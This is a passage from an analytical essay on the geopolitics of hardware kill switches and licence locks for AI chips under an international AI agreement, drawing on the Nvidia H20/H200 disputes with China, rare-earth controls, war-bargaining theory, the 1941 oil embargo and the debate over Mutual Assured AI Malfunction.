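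Sovereignty is a concern for weaker states too, since they may have a switch in their data centres without holding a key. Key holders with equal votes can also have unequal exposure. Gomes cites 2025 estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. Suppose that A has 75 units of computing power, B has 15 and C has 10, and that all three must sign a shared update. By refusing, C can stop all 100 units while losing only 10 of its own. A would therefore risk much more than C by accepting the arrangement, unless C's economy relied as heavily on its 10 units, or on services from A's data centres, as A's economy did on its 75.

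Most countries would not be in C's position. According to a 2024 study that Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, the groups of data centres from which companies rent out computing, and only 30 of those countries offer GPUs in them. A hospital in another country might depend on a model running in A's data centres, and a veto by C could cut the hospital off even though its own government had no chips to license and no key. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur could check compliance and settle disputes, so that wealthy countries did not control the whole process. If smaller states shared one approver's signature, as Aarne and Petrie propose, they would have a say in new rules, but they would first have to agree on when to sign.

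## Dependence used as a weapon, and replacement of the controlled chips

A government that dislikes depending on a foreign signature can bargain for its own key, or it can carry out a hardware purge, removing or replacing the chips that others could disable. If A's power to shut down B's computing leads B to purge its hardware, A can no longer shut down B's chips and may lose its leverage without ever having used it.

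### Hubs and the states that control them

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed trade as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Eichengreen (2026) explains the book's "influence effect", in which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that an interruption hurts its partners more than itself. For example, a large country that buys most of a small neighbour's grain could find other sellers within weeks, while the neighbour might need years to find other buyers. Both would lose if trade stopped, but the large country could threaten to stop it at much less risk.

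Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, extended the argument from pairs of countries to networks. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. New users tend to join the nodes that already have the most ties, and central firms learn more because they handle more business. Over time, a few nodes become hubs that almost everyone has to use. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a state with legal authority over a hub can use it to watch other states or cut them off, which Farrell and Newman call weaponized interdependence.

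Farrell and Newman call surveillance the "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone, and denial of access the "chokepoint effect". SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers, has been used for both. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury compelled it to hand over data on transfers, and in 2012 American and European pressure led it to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks.

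To use control of a hub as a weapon, a state also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States collected a great deal of intelligence from the internet companies on its territory, but Farrell and Newman argue that it lacked the institutions to make those companies cut other countries off. They add that oil markets have too many sellers to offer a single point of control.

AI chips resemble banking more than oil because so many developers rely on Nvidia's hardware and software. The American government can deny a country new chips by refusing export licences, but the country can keep using the chips it already has. A remote shutdown would stop those chips from working. Disputes over chip exports therefore show how countries respond to a much milder threat than the lock in an AI agreement.

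### How control can undermine itself

Farrell and Newman expect states that fear this kind of pressure to isolate themselves, turn the network against the state that controls it, or build alternatives. Applied to remote shutdown, the backlash argument has four premises:

1. The control becomes visible, through use, a threat or a credible suspicion.
2. The target expects the holder to use it.
3. Alternatives that were too expensive become worth their price.
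4. As the target adopts them, the holder's leverage shrinks.

The third premise follows the same reasoning as buying insurance. Suppose B would lose 10 points a year by using chips outside A's control, because they are more expensive or perform worse, and would lose 100 points in a shutdown. B should switch if it thinks the chance of a shutdown in any year exceeds 10%. If it puts the chance at 2%, it keeps buying the controlled chips, but it switches if a quarrel raises its estimate to 15%, even though neither kind of chip has changed.

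An agreement could weaken the second premise, because a state that trusts the rules and intends to follow them has less reason to expect a shutdown. The fourth premise can fail if the alternatives handle only less demanding work and the target still needs the hub for the rest. Companies may also resist switching, since each benefits from using the same product as everyone else, so their government may have to overrule them.

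Farrell and Newman offer two early examples of backlash. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from global supply chains in 2018, China's government appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips. After Western politicians discussed removing Russia from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", and Russia explored other payment systems. But both examples are of plans, and a plan to replace a hub does not reduce its owner's leverage until the replacement works.

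### The H20 and H200 disputes

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result. In July the company said sales would resume because the government had promised to lift the restriction.

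China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, then summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20. It said American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely. In Nvidia's August denial, its chief security officer, David Reber, compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia says its AI chips have no 'kill switches and backdoors'*.

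That summer, the regulator informally told Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to pause new H20 orders, according to Patria.cz's *Čína zvažuje omezení přístupu k čipům Nvidie navzdory Trumpovu povolení*, citing the *Financial Times*. Nvidia told suppliers in August to pause H20 production, according to Outlook Business' *China Tightens the Screws on Nvidia's AI Chips Import*. In September, Chinese authorities reportedly ordered leading technology companies to cancel their existing orders for Nvidia's AI chips, and by October customs officers were checking shipments at major ports.

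American policy changed again in December 2025, when President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that the rule capped exports to China at half the number of chips shipped to American customers and required each chip to pass tests in the United States, and that a 25% tariff applied.

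Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each. But in the week of the American rule, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials told companies to buy it only if necessary. According to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), Reuters learned this from unnamed sources, one of whom called it "basically a ban for now".

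The ban was incomplete. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report carried by CNA, states that by November 2026 several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 waited in Hong Kong. In July, officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training, but wanted them to favour Chinese chips for inference, the work of running a finished model.

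On 16 November the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in other countries. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that exports of these chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence. The next day, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

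The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia gave no reason for stopping the sales. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the leading advocate of sales to China, had left the week before amid allegations of Chinese espionage, which Beijing denied. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought that Nvidia wanted to reassure American regulators. But Nvidia had little of this trade left to lose. In The Vanguard's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that China had largely refused the H200 even before Nvidia stopped shipping it.

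### Fear of a switch, or an older plan

The Chinese regulator publicly named remote shutdown as a reason for its summons, the American government published its rules, and Nvidia confirmed that shipments had ended. Reports of the Chinese purchasing guidance, however, rely on unnamed sources. Reuters' sources did not know whether the Chinese government meant to keep the H200 out of China, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks.

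The rival explanation is that China would have pushed out Nvidia's chips even if it had not suspected a kill switch. The government made chips a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, ten years before the summons. Some of the measures it considered for the H200 also look like industrial policy. One would have required buyers to explain why Chinese chips would not meet their needs. Another, described in Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), would have required them to buy a fixed ratio of Chinese chips with every H200. A fixed ratio would be a weak defence against a remote shutdown, since China would still be importing the foreign chips.

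The reported preference for Chinese chips in inference fits both explanations. A government that feared a shutdown would want to protect the models people use every day, because their failure would disrupt the economy at once. But Chinese chips are also most competitive in inference, so a government that only wanted to help its chipmakers would start with inference too.

The older plan shows that China's policy did not begin with the H20 dispute, but it is weaker evidence against the backlash argument in general. If Farrell and Newman are right about ZTE, an earlier American cut-off had already strengthened China's wish for independence. In 2025 Chinese buyers also saw Washington block the H20 and then release it within about three months, which would have been a good reason to distrust American supply even if nobody had mentioned kill switches.

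Some American officials seem to have accepted the backlash argument. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that they came to think H200 sales could slow China's drive for independence. If Beijing saw the policy the same way, it had an obvious reason to refuse the chips. The research firm Bernstein forecast that Nvidia would have 30% to 35% of the Chinese market in 2026 if Beijing admitted the H200, but only 8% if it did not, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*.

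The dispute is therefore fairly good evidence that a large state will turn away useful foreign chips when it distrusts the supplier. It is much weaker evidence about how a state would respond to a remote shutdown written into a treaty, because China had not agreed to any shutdown switch, could not inspect one and had been promised nothing in return for accepting one.

### How far China has replaced Nvidia

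Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen fast. Huang said that it was once about 95%. Bernstein puts it at about 40% in 2025 and expects 8% in 2026, with about 50% going to Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, Folha de Pernambuco's *China* reports. Software has begun to move to Chinese chips too. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026, and the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Tencent offered the model within hours of its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

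These shares exaggerate the replacement because they count only one year's sales, not the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still use. They also leave out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the American rule on remote access could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue because other customers are waiting, but the forecast suggests that Chinese companies have relied heavily on chips outside China.

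The companies' demand for Nvidia's products is still high. By late October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China, roughly three times its price a year earlier. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Bernstein valued China's entire AI chip market in 2025 at about $20 billion. If Beijing lets those cards in, the forecast of an 8% share for Nvidia will probably be far too low.

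Training is the hardest work to move to Chinese chips. The H200 still has capabilities that Chinese chips lack, and engineers who switch to Huawei's software have to convert and retune their models. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. An AI agreement would mainly limit frontier training, so B could replace most of the chips that serve its public and still depend on A's side for the work that the agreement restricts.

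### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in motors, phones and missiles, and China processes most of the world's supply. In 2010, after a collision at sea near the Senkaku Islands, other governments accused China of halting exports to Japan. Researchers still disagree about whether China meant to coerce Japan or was speeding up cuts it had already planned. Japan, the United States and the European Union treated the episode as coercion, brought a case at the World Trade Organization and began looking for other suppliers.

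The first three premises of the backlash argument held reasonably well in this case. The control had become visible, the targets feared its use, and they were willing to pay for alternatives. The fourth premise largely failed, because China still controlled over 90% of rare earth processing more than a decade later. Chinese buyers moved away from Nvidia much faster, perhaps because Beijing could tell a few large companies what to buy.

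China used this surviving leverage in October 2025. The United States had just extended its technology export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies, and China responded with sweeping controls on rare earth exports. On 30 October the two governments agreed to suspend both measures for a year, as Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports. They later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. Under the truce, Washington was to hold off on new technology restrictions in return for a steady flow of minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

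China therefore won some relief without replacing any chips. B could also protect its licences by controlling something A needs, which would be quicker than a purge. In Hirschman's terms, B would be making an interruption more harmful to A. The hostage exchange described earlier would then involve minerals as well as computing power, and the blocs would not need to rely equally on AI.

However, counter-pressure has only partly worked. The American rule on remote access came while the truce was still in force. The United States also complained that it was getting too few minerals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found that China's rare earth exports to the United States remained about 75% lower than before the controls, according to CNN's *トランプ氏と習氏、AI分野での協力誇示 それでも突きつけられる厳しい現実*.

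China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the new rule. China could restore its ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November. But NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* says new rare earth controls would wreck the truce, which China also wanted to keep. Restricting mineral exports again would also give American companies another reason to find suppliers elsewhere.

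### How long a purge would take bloc B

Whether a purge defeats A's threat depends on how quickly B can install chips that A cannot lock. In *《經濟學人》輝達中國市占跌至8%！華為AI晶片奪半壁江山、出口管制改寫市場*, 莊 reports a Bernstein estimate that Chinese suppliers could meet 39% of China's demand for AI chips in 2026. This figure can serve as an example rate, but it is a share of one year's purchases, so it has to be converted into a share of the chips in use.

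Suppose, for illustration, that B has 100 units of licensed computing power and wants to add 50 a year. If its own factories supply 39% of the added units, they produce 19.5 a year. Suppose also that the agreement exempts these chips from A's lock. B would then have about 20 uncontrolled units at the end of a 12-month notice period. With the 90-day renewal dates used earlier, its last licences could run until day 450, when it would have about 24. If B left without notice, it would have only about 5 when its last licensed chip stopped on day 90.

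The extended model, again with winning worth 2, can show whether this is enough. Assume that B's chance of winning after a shutdown rises linearly with its number of uncontrolled chips, from 30% with none to 70% with 100 units. To isolate the effect of the purge, the calculation ignores the time a notice period gives A to prepare.

| When B starts the purge | Uncontrolled units when the last licence expires | Reliability the lock needs to deter B |
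|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36% |
| On the day it leaves without notice | 5 | 38% |
| On the day it gives 12 months' notice | 24 | 48% |
| One year before notice | 44 | 64% |
| Two years before notice | 63 | 98% |
| Three years before notice | 83 | Even 100% is too little |

If B starts replacing its controlled chips only when it gives notice, the threat weakens but most of it remains. The threat disappears once B has about 64 uncontrolled units, which takes 3.3 years at this rate, so B would have to start a little over two years before giving notice. If A made the last licences end on the day of withdrawal, B would have to start about three months earlier.

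A shorter notice period also helps A. With the four months Finke proposes, B would have only 6 or 7 uncontrolled units on the day it left. A has to weigh that advantage against its own need for time to prepare.

The result depends heavily on B's rate of production. 莊 also reports Bernstein's projection that Chinese supply will exceed demand in 2028. If B's factories could supply all 50 units a year, B would have 64 uncontrolled units after about 467 days. It could then start the purge only about two weeks before giving notice and still escape the threat. A lock that deters B when the agreement begins might no longer deter it a few years later.

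Refusing A's chips protects B only if it makes B's own factories grow faster or keeps hospitals and banks from relying on chips that A could shut down. Without those effects, turning away the 30.5 licensed units B would otherwise buy each year leaves it with the same 19.5 new uncontrolled units and less computing power overall. A should therefore pay more attention to B's output of uncontrolled chips than to its imports. By that measure, China's refusal of the H200 looks more like an investment in future independence than protection against a shutdown now.

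The agreement could close this route by requiring the lock in chips B makes for itself, as the original example did. Any unlocked chip would then be a violation, whether B installed it openly or built it in an undeclared plant, and A could respond while B still depended on licensed chips. B could still stockpile unlocked chips before joining, so A would need a count of B's existing chips before the agreement took effect.

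## Military action against the switch or its holder

B would need years to replace its chips, and A might refuse to sign B's licences much sooner than that, so B could consider using force. If A seemed about to stop signing licences during a crisis, B might have a motive for a pre-emptive attack, in which a state expects imminent harm and strikes first. If B feared that A would abuse the switch after pulling further ahead in AI, it might have a motive for a preventive attack, in which a state expects the danger to grow and would rather fight now than later, when it is weaker.

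### What force could achieve

If B's chips stopped only when A sent a command, B could protect them by destroying whatever sent it. Under a licence scheme, the same attack would cut off B's supply of new licences, and its chips would stop when their current ones expired. Expiring licences therefore remove the simplest military reason to attack the switch.

B might still use force to capture a signing key, to frighten A into signing, or to destroy A's own computing power. If B's 100 units are locked and A's 100 are running, destroying A's is the only way to close the gap without getting B's chips working again. If C could sign instead of A, B might threaten C, which may be easier to frighten.

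### Striking first

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling imagines a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy if the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. The householder's suspicion gives the burglar a reason to suspect him, which makes the householder's own suspicion more reasonable.

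In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) doubts that this fear alone starts wars. If two states would attack only because each expected the other to, they should be able to solve the problem by talking. Fearon thinks the danger is greater when moving first brings a large advantage. In his example, two gunslingers each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

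Suppose A's chance of winning a war is p_f if it strikes first and p_s if B does, and that war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. Fearon shows that a peaceful settlement can hold only if

p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B.

If A has a 60% chance of winning a war when it strikes first and a 40% chance when the other side does, and war would do each side damage worth 15% of the stakes, peace can hold because the 20-point advantage of striking first is smaller than the combined damage of 30 points. If the damage to each side were only 8%, the combined damage would be 16 points, and at least one side would gain by attacking under any settlement.

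A shutdown could be the first act of a war. Kellerman points out in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that the American government could plausibly order exporters to disable chips remotely in wartime. If B's armed forces used licensed chips to find targets or analyze intelligence, B would have a reason to attack before the chips locked.

Refusing to renew licences would be too slow for a surprise attack, though. If 90-day licences expire evenly over time, a third of B's chips are still running 60 days after A stops signing, and B can use that time to negotiate. If all the licences expired on the same day, B would face a single deadline for its whole fleet, and its generals may want to take military action before then.

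Leaders in July 1914 rated the advantage of striking first very highly, but Fearon does not find them arguing that it made war unavoidable. He thinks such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. By this reasoning, a licence deadline is most dangerous when the blocs are already quarrelling over something else.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common than pre-emptive ones. A declining state might accept a fair settlement if it could be sure the settlement would last, but the rising state will be able to demand more later and cannot commit to not doing so. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once the rising state was dominant. War can therefore break out even if neither state misunderstands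 the other. The declining state may not even fear an invasion, since it may fight only to avoid the terms it would have to accept later.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats pre-emption and prevention as forms of the same problem, a large and rapid shift in power. A state that gives up the chance to strike first hands that chance to its rival, which shifts power too. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state prefers war when

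Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning a war and d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. The shift needed to cause a war rises quickly with the damage:

| Share of the stakes destroyed by war | Fall in the chance of winning that makes war worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 30% | More than 43 points |
| 50% or more | No possible fall is enough |

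Suppose a shutdown would cut B's chance of winning a war from 50% to 20%. B would fight to avoid this 30-point fall if war destroyed 20% of the stakes, but not if it destroyed 30%. If B thought the shutdown had only an even chance of happening, the expected fall would be 15 points, and B would not fight in either case. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of the stakes, so B's leaders would fight only if they believed they could keep the war limited.

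The speed of the shift also matters. If B is replacing its controlled chips, A is the one losing leverage and might attack before it is gone. At the production rate used earlier, 19.5 uncontrolled units a year, A would have about three years to adjust the bargain. If a software flaw let B free its whole stock overnight, A would have no time to adjust it.

Control of a switch, like control of strategic territory, also makes its holder stronger in the next dispute. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, and the Soviet Union attacked. Fearon says the Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. B might likewise resist a small extension of the lock, such as to chips in military laboratories, because of what A could demand afterwards.

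Powell describes another route to war, in which a state can deter its rival but finds it too expensive to do so forever. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of staying permanently ready for a Soviet attack might "drive us to war". In Powell's model, at least one side prefers war if the lasting damage from fighting is smaller than the combined yearly cost of guarding against it. If war would destroy 20% of the blocs' resources, they would have to spend more than 20% of their income on defence to meet this condition, and most states spend only a few per cent. Living with the switch would have to be extraordinarily expensive for B before this became a good reason to fight.

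Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that all these explanations leave unclear how fighting solves the problem of trust unless one side is destroyed. If B wrecks A's data centres and A rebuilds them, B faces the same problem again with a more hostile rival.

Taken together, these arguments suggest that B would prefer force to living with the switch only if its leaders believed the following:

1. A shutdown is likely and would quickly cost B much of its power.
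2. B cannot replace its chips in time or get the signatures it needs from someone else.
3. A's promises of restraint are worth little.
4. An attack would gain B something lasting, such as working chips or a badly weakened rival.
5. The war would stay small enough for that gain to be worth it.

A licence scheme makes a lasting gain harder to achieve, and nuclear weapons make it harder to count on a war staying small. But A might not know what B's leaders believe. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders refused to compromise because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack. Japan's chief of staff gave his forces a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked immediately. Fearon explains that Japan could not reveal why it rated its chances so highly without making its plan less likely to work. B would face the same problem if it tried to warn A that refusing a licence would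 mean war.

### The oil embargo of 1941

In late July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch East Indies took similar steps. Japan bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and each shipment now needed an export licence and a release of frozen money to pay for it. American officials stopped the oil by never releasing the money, much as a key holder would stop chips by withholding approval.

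Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. In *The 1941 De Facto Embargo on Oil to Japan*, Anderson (1975) argues that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through, but that officials, above all Dean Acheson at the State Department, blocked it. By the time Roosevelt learned of this in September, relaxing the policy would have looked like weakness. In *Threshold of War*, Heinrichs (1988) thinks Roosevelt chose a full embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union. If Anderson is right, the officials who process A's renewals could similarly begin a shutdown that A's government had not chosen.

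At the end of July, Admiral Nagano, the chief of the Japanese naval staff, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last about two years, or 18 months if the country went to war. Each month of negotiation used up fuel that the fleet would need. Japanese planners also expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the strength of America's in late 1941 to about 30% by 1944, because Congress had approved a shipbuilding programme in 1940.

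On 6 September Japan's leaders agreed to prepare for war by late October while continuing to negotiate. On 5 November General Tojo, by then prime minister, warned that the armed forces would have no oil in two years. On 26 November the United States asked Japan to withdraw from China and Indochina as part of a settlement that would restore trade. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and several British and American possessions in Asia. It wanted to keep the American fleet away while it seized the oil of the Dutch East Indies.

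This sequence fits the preventive argument well. Japan's leaders expected their country to grow weaker, found the terms for renewed trade unacceptable, and had a replacement supply within reach of their forces. They went to war although few of them were confident of winning a long one.

Historians also dispute how far the embargo caused the war. Some argue that it forced Japan to choose between retreat and attack, and that Japan otherwise had no pressing reason to fight the United States in 1941. But on 2 July, before the freeze, Japan's leaders had decided to advance southwards even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. *Japan Prepares for Total War* (Barnhart, 1987) traces the conflict to a search for economic self-sufficiency that began after the First World War. These accounts are partly compatible, since the embargo may have determined when Japan attacked, while older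 ambitions explain why it would not accept the American terms.

Japan's ships could not fight without oil, but most of B's weapons would still work after its data centres stopped, so B would have less reason than Japan had to think it must fight now or never. Japan could also pump oil from captured wells, whereas B would gain little by capturing chips that needed A's signature, and a captured chip factory would still rely on foreign equipment and materials.

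B's position would be worse than Japan's in another respect. Japan had a two-year oil reserve, but nobody can store computing power, so B would have only the time left on its licences, an average of 45 days. Diplomats would have much less time than in 1941, when the oil shortage took more than four months to lead to war.

The embargo is also famous because it ended in war, and not every embargo does. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States. British intelligence thought Washington might seize oilfields in the Persian Gulf, but the United States never did, and the producers lifted their embargo the following March. The United States had large supplies of its own and could buy oil elsewhere, and a state that can withstand a cut-off has much less reason to fight over it.

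### Expected trade and present trade

Copeland (2015), in *Economic Interdependence and War*, offers a general explanation for cases like Japan's. In liberal theories, trade discourages war because states want to keep its benefits, while in realist theories, dependence makes states feel vulnerable and more likely to fight. Copeland argues that either can be right, depending on what leaders expect to happen to trade. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a strong interest in peace, but one that expects its rivals to cut it off may fight while it still can, even if trade is flourishing.

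Suppose, using invented numbers, that B gains 40 points from using licensed chips and would lose 60 if A cut it off after it had come to rely on them. If B sees a 90% chance that A will keep signing, the arrangement is worth 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60 = 30 points. At 50%, it is worth −10. The value turns negative below 60%, and B's estimate could fall below that while every chip was still running. For a state a quarter as dependent, the break-even point is the same, but the value at 50% is only −2.5. Greater dependence therefore increases the expected gain above 60% and the expected loss below it.

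Copeland tests the theory on wars and crises among the great powers since 1790. The main difficulty is establishing what leaders really expected, since a government that wants war for other reasons can claim that its enemies are strangling its economy. Japan's leaders wrote about oil in private planning documents as well as in public, which makes that case more convincing than most.

If Copeland is right, B's expectations about the next renewal are a better guide to the risk of war than the amount of AI business B does under the agreement. A threat from A over an unrelated dispute could worsen those expectations even if A then signed every licence on time.

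### A wargame about disabling attacks

Governments seldom record how they would react to a hidden weakness in their own defences. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied this in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, using a wargame with 580 players. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a crisis with another. The researchers ran four versions of the game, varying whether a team had a secret cyber exploit that could disrupt the other state's nuclear command system and whether it knew of a similar vulnerability in its own.

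The researchers found that vulnerability to a disabling attack gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons sooner, which is evidence against the idea that fear of such an attack causes pre-emption. The teams with the exploit were more worrying, because confidence in it encouraged aggressive campaigns against the enemy's forces. Vulnerability had a less direct effect, encouraging some teams to authorise subordinates in advance to launch, or to automate the response, which could make an accidental war more likely.

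These results suggest that bloc A, which holds the switch, may be more dangerous than bloc B, which is exposed to it. A might take more risks in a crisis because it believes it could disable B. B might not attack, but it could set its forces to retaliate automatically if its chips locked. That would be especially dangerous in a system where a software fault can make licences fail, because the fault could trigger the retaliation.

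The comparison is loose, however. The players faced an uncertain flaw in a nuclear command system, while B would know exactly which chips A could lock. Avoiding nuclear use is also a low standard of restraint, since B might prefer a cyberattack or a conventional strike. The game covered one crisis, so it is better evidence about pre-emption than about how a government would act as its position declined over years. Teams made the decisions, so there were far fewer than 580 independent results, and the players' own countries were not at risk.

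### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Even without any agreement, states could also threaten to disable one another's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if one state sought sole dominance in AI, its rivals would sabotage its project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. A state that expects this should hold back. They believe MAIM already describes relations between the major powers, and compare it to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

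One weakness of the analogy is that it is harder to tell when a rival's AI project has gone too far than to recognise a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states could see enough of each other's projects or be sure that sabotage would stop them. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to be strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage the project. They think that visibility is high while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

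Visibility is similarly important in research on preventive war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that a state will not begin a threatening build-up if it knows that a rival would notice and attack. In their account, war becomes likely when the rival cannot tell whether a build-up is under way. MAIM is therefore most likely to fail when a state hides its AI work or rivals suspect it of doing so.

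Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could make the standoff safer by explaining in advance how they would respond to different provocations, keeping data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. In a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states cannot trust a rival not to use superintelligence against them, and that deterrence is the best available option. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects governments to ignore the danger, but it does not show that a government would recognise the right moment to act, or that the sabotaged state would accept its loss without retaliating.

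An agreed switch would achieve some of what sabotage does without a break-in. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world of threatened sabotage and low in one with an internationally agreed off switch. The ratings are their own judgements, and the off switch is the outcome they favour. The low rating also assumes a cooperative world, and a switch that one bloc uses against another despite its objections is closer to sabotage.

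### Promises not to exploit a lead

B may fear what A will do with superior AI more than it fears the lock. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure rivals who thought it was about to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting power to get its way over everyone else. They write that such an advantage may not be possible, but that a rival who believed in it might risk even nuclear war to stop the project. They note that experts disagree widely about how likely such a preventive war is.

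Reassurance is difficult for two reasons. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a state that has become far richer and stronger. And a government that sincerely intends to behave well may change its mind, or lose office, once dominance is within reach.

Patell and Guest model the problem as a game. The leading state signals restraint, and the other side decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. The leader's promise of restraint holds only if breaking it would lose the leader at least as much as an aggressive leader would gain from dominance. If that gain is worth 50, a penalty of 40 doesn't reassure the other side. Paying 50 in advance doesn't help either, because the money would be gone whatever the leader did later. An aggressive leader would pay it too, wait until it was dominant, and then exploit its position.

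Preventing an attack is easier if the rival is unsure that it would be exploited. Suppose rival B would lose 100 if A exploited a decisive advantage and 40 in a preventive war. B should wait as long as it puts the chance of exploitation below 40%. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that A would then get it, and a 70% chance that A would then abuse it, the overall chance is 21%. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 21, less than the 40 from war, so B does not attack. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why modest reassurance might be enough to prevent an attack.

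One of the paper's proposals is to place AI chips in a third country that could seize them, which resembles an option in the notes to Article XV. The United States would keep using its chips remotely unless it broke its promise. A powerful enough state might take the chips back by force or build others at home, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such terms today. Under another proposal, a state's own key assets would lock automatically if it launched a first strike, but a false alarm could disarm an innocent country.

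Both ideas put the leading state's assets at risk to reassure the weaker one. A switch that only A holds instead adds to the power that B already fears. If B can also lock A's chips, A has more to lose by exploiting its lead, and B has less reason to attack before A gets further ahead.

### A shutdown in place of bombing

Some of the risk of war exists without any switch. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows its parties to attack the hardware of a state that is developing superintelligence. If B left the agreement and began to race, A's government might refuse licences, if it had that power, instead of bombing B's data centres. Refusing licences need not kill anyone directly, and it can be reversed.

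Some evidence suggests that people treat such measures differently from bombing. *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (Kreps and Schneider, 2019) found in survey experiments that Americans were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for other attacks of comparable effect. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war over it. The journalist David Sanger reported that the United States had developed the worm partly to persuade Israel not to bomb the programme. But Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025, so the sabotage only postponed the use of force.

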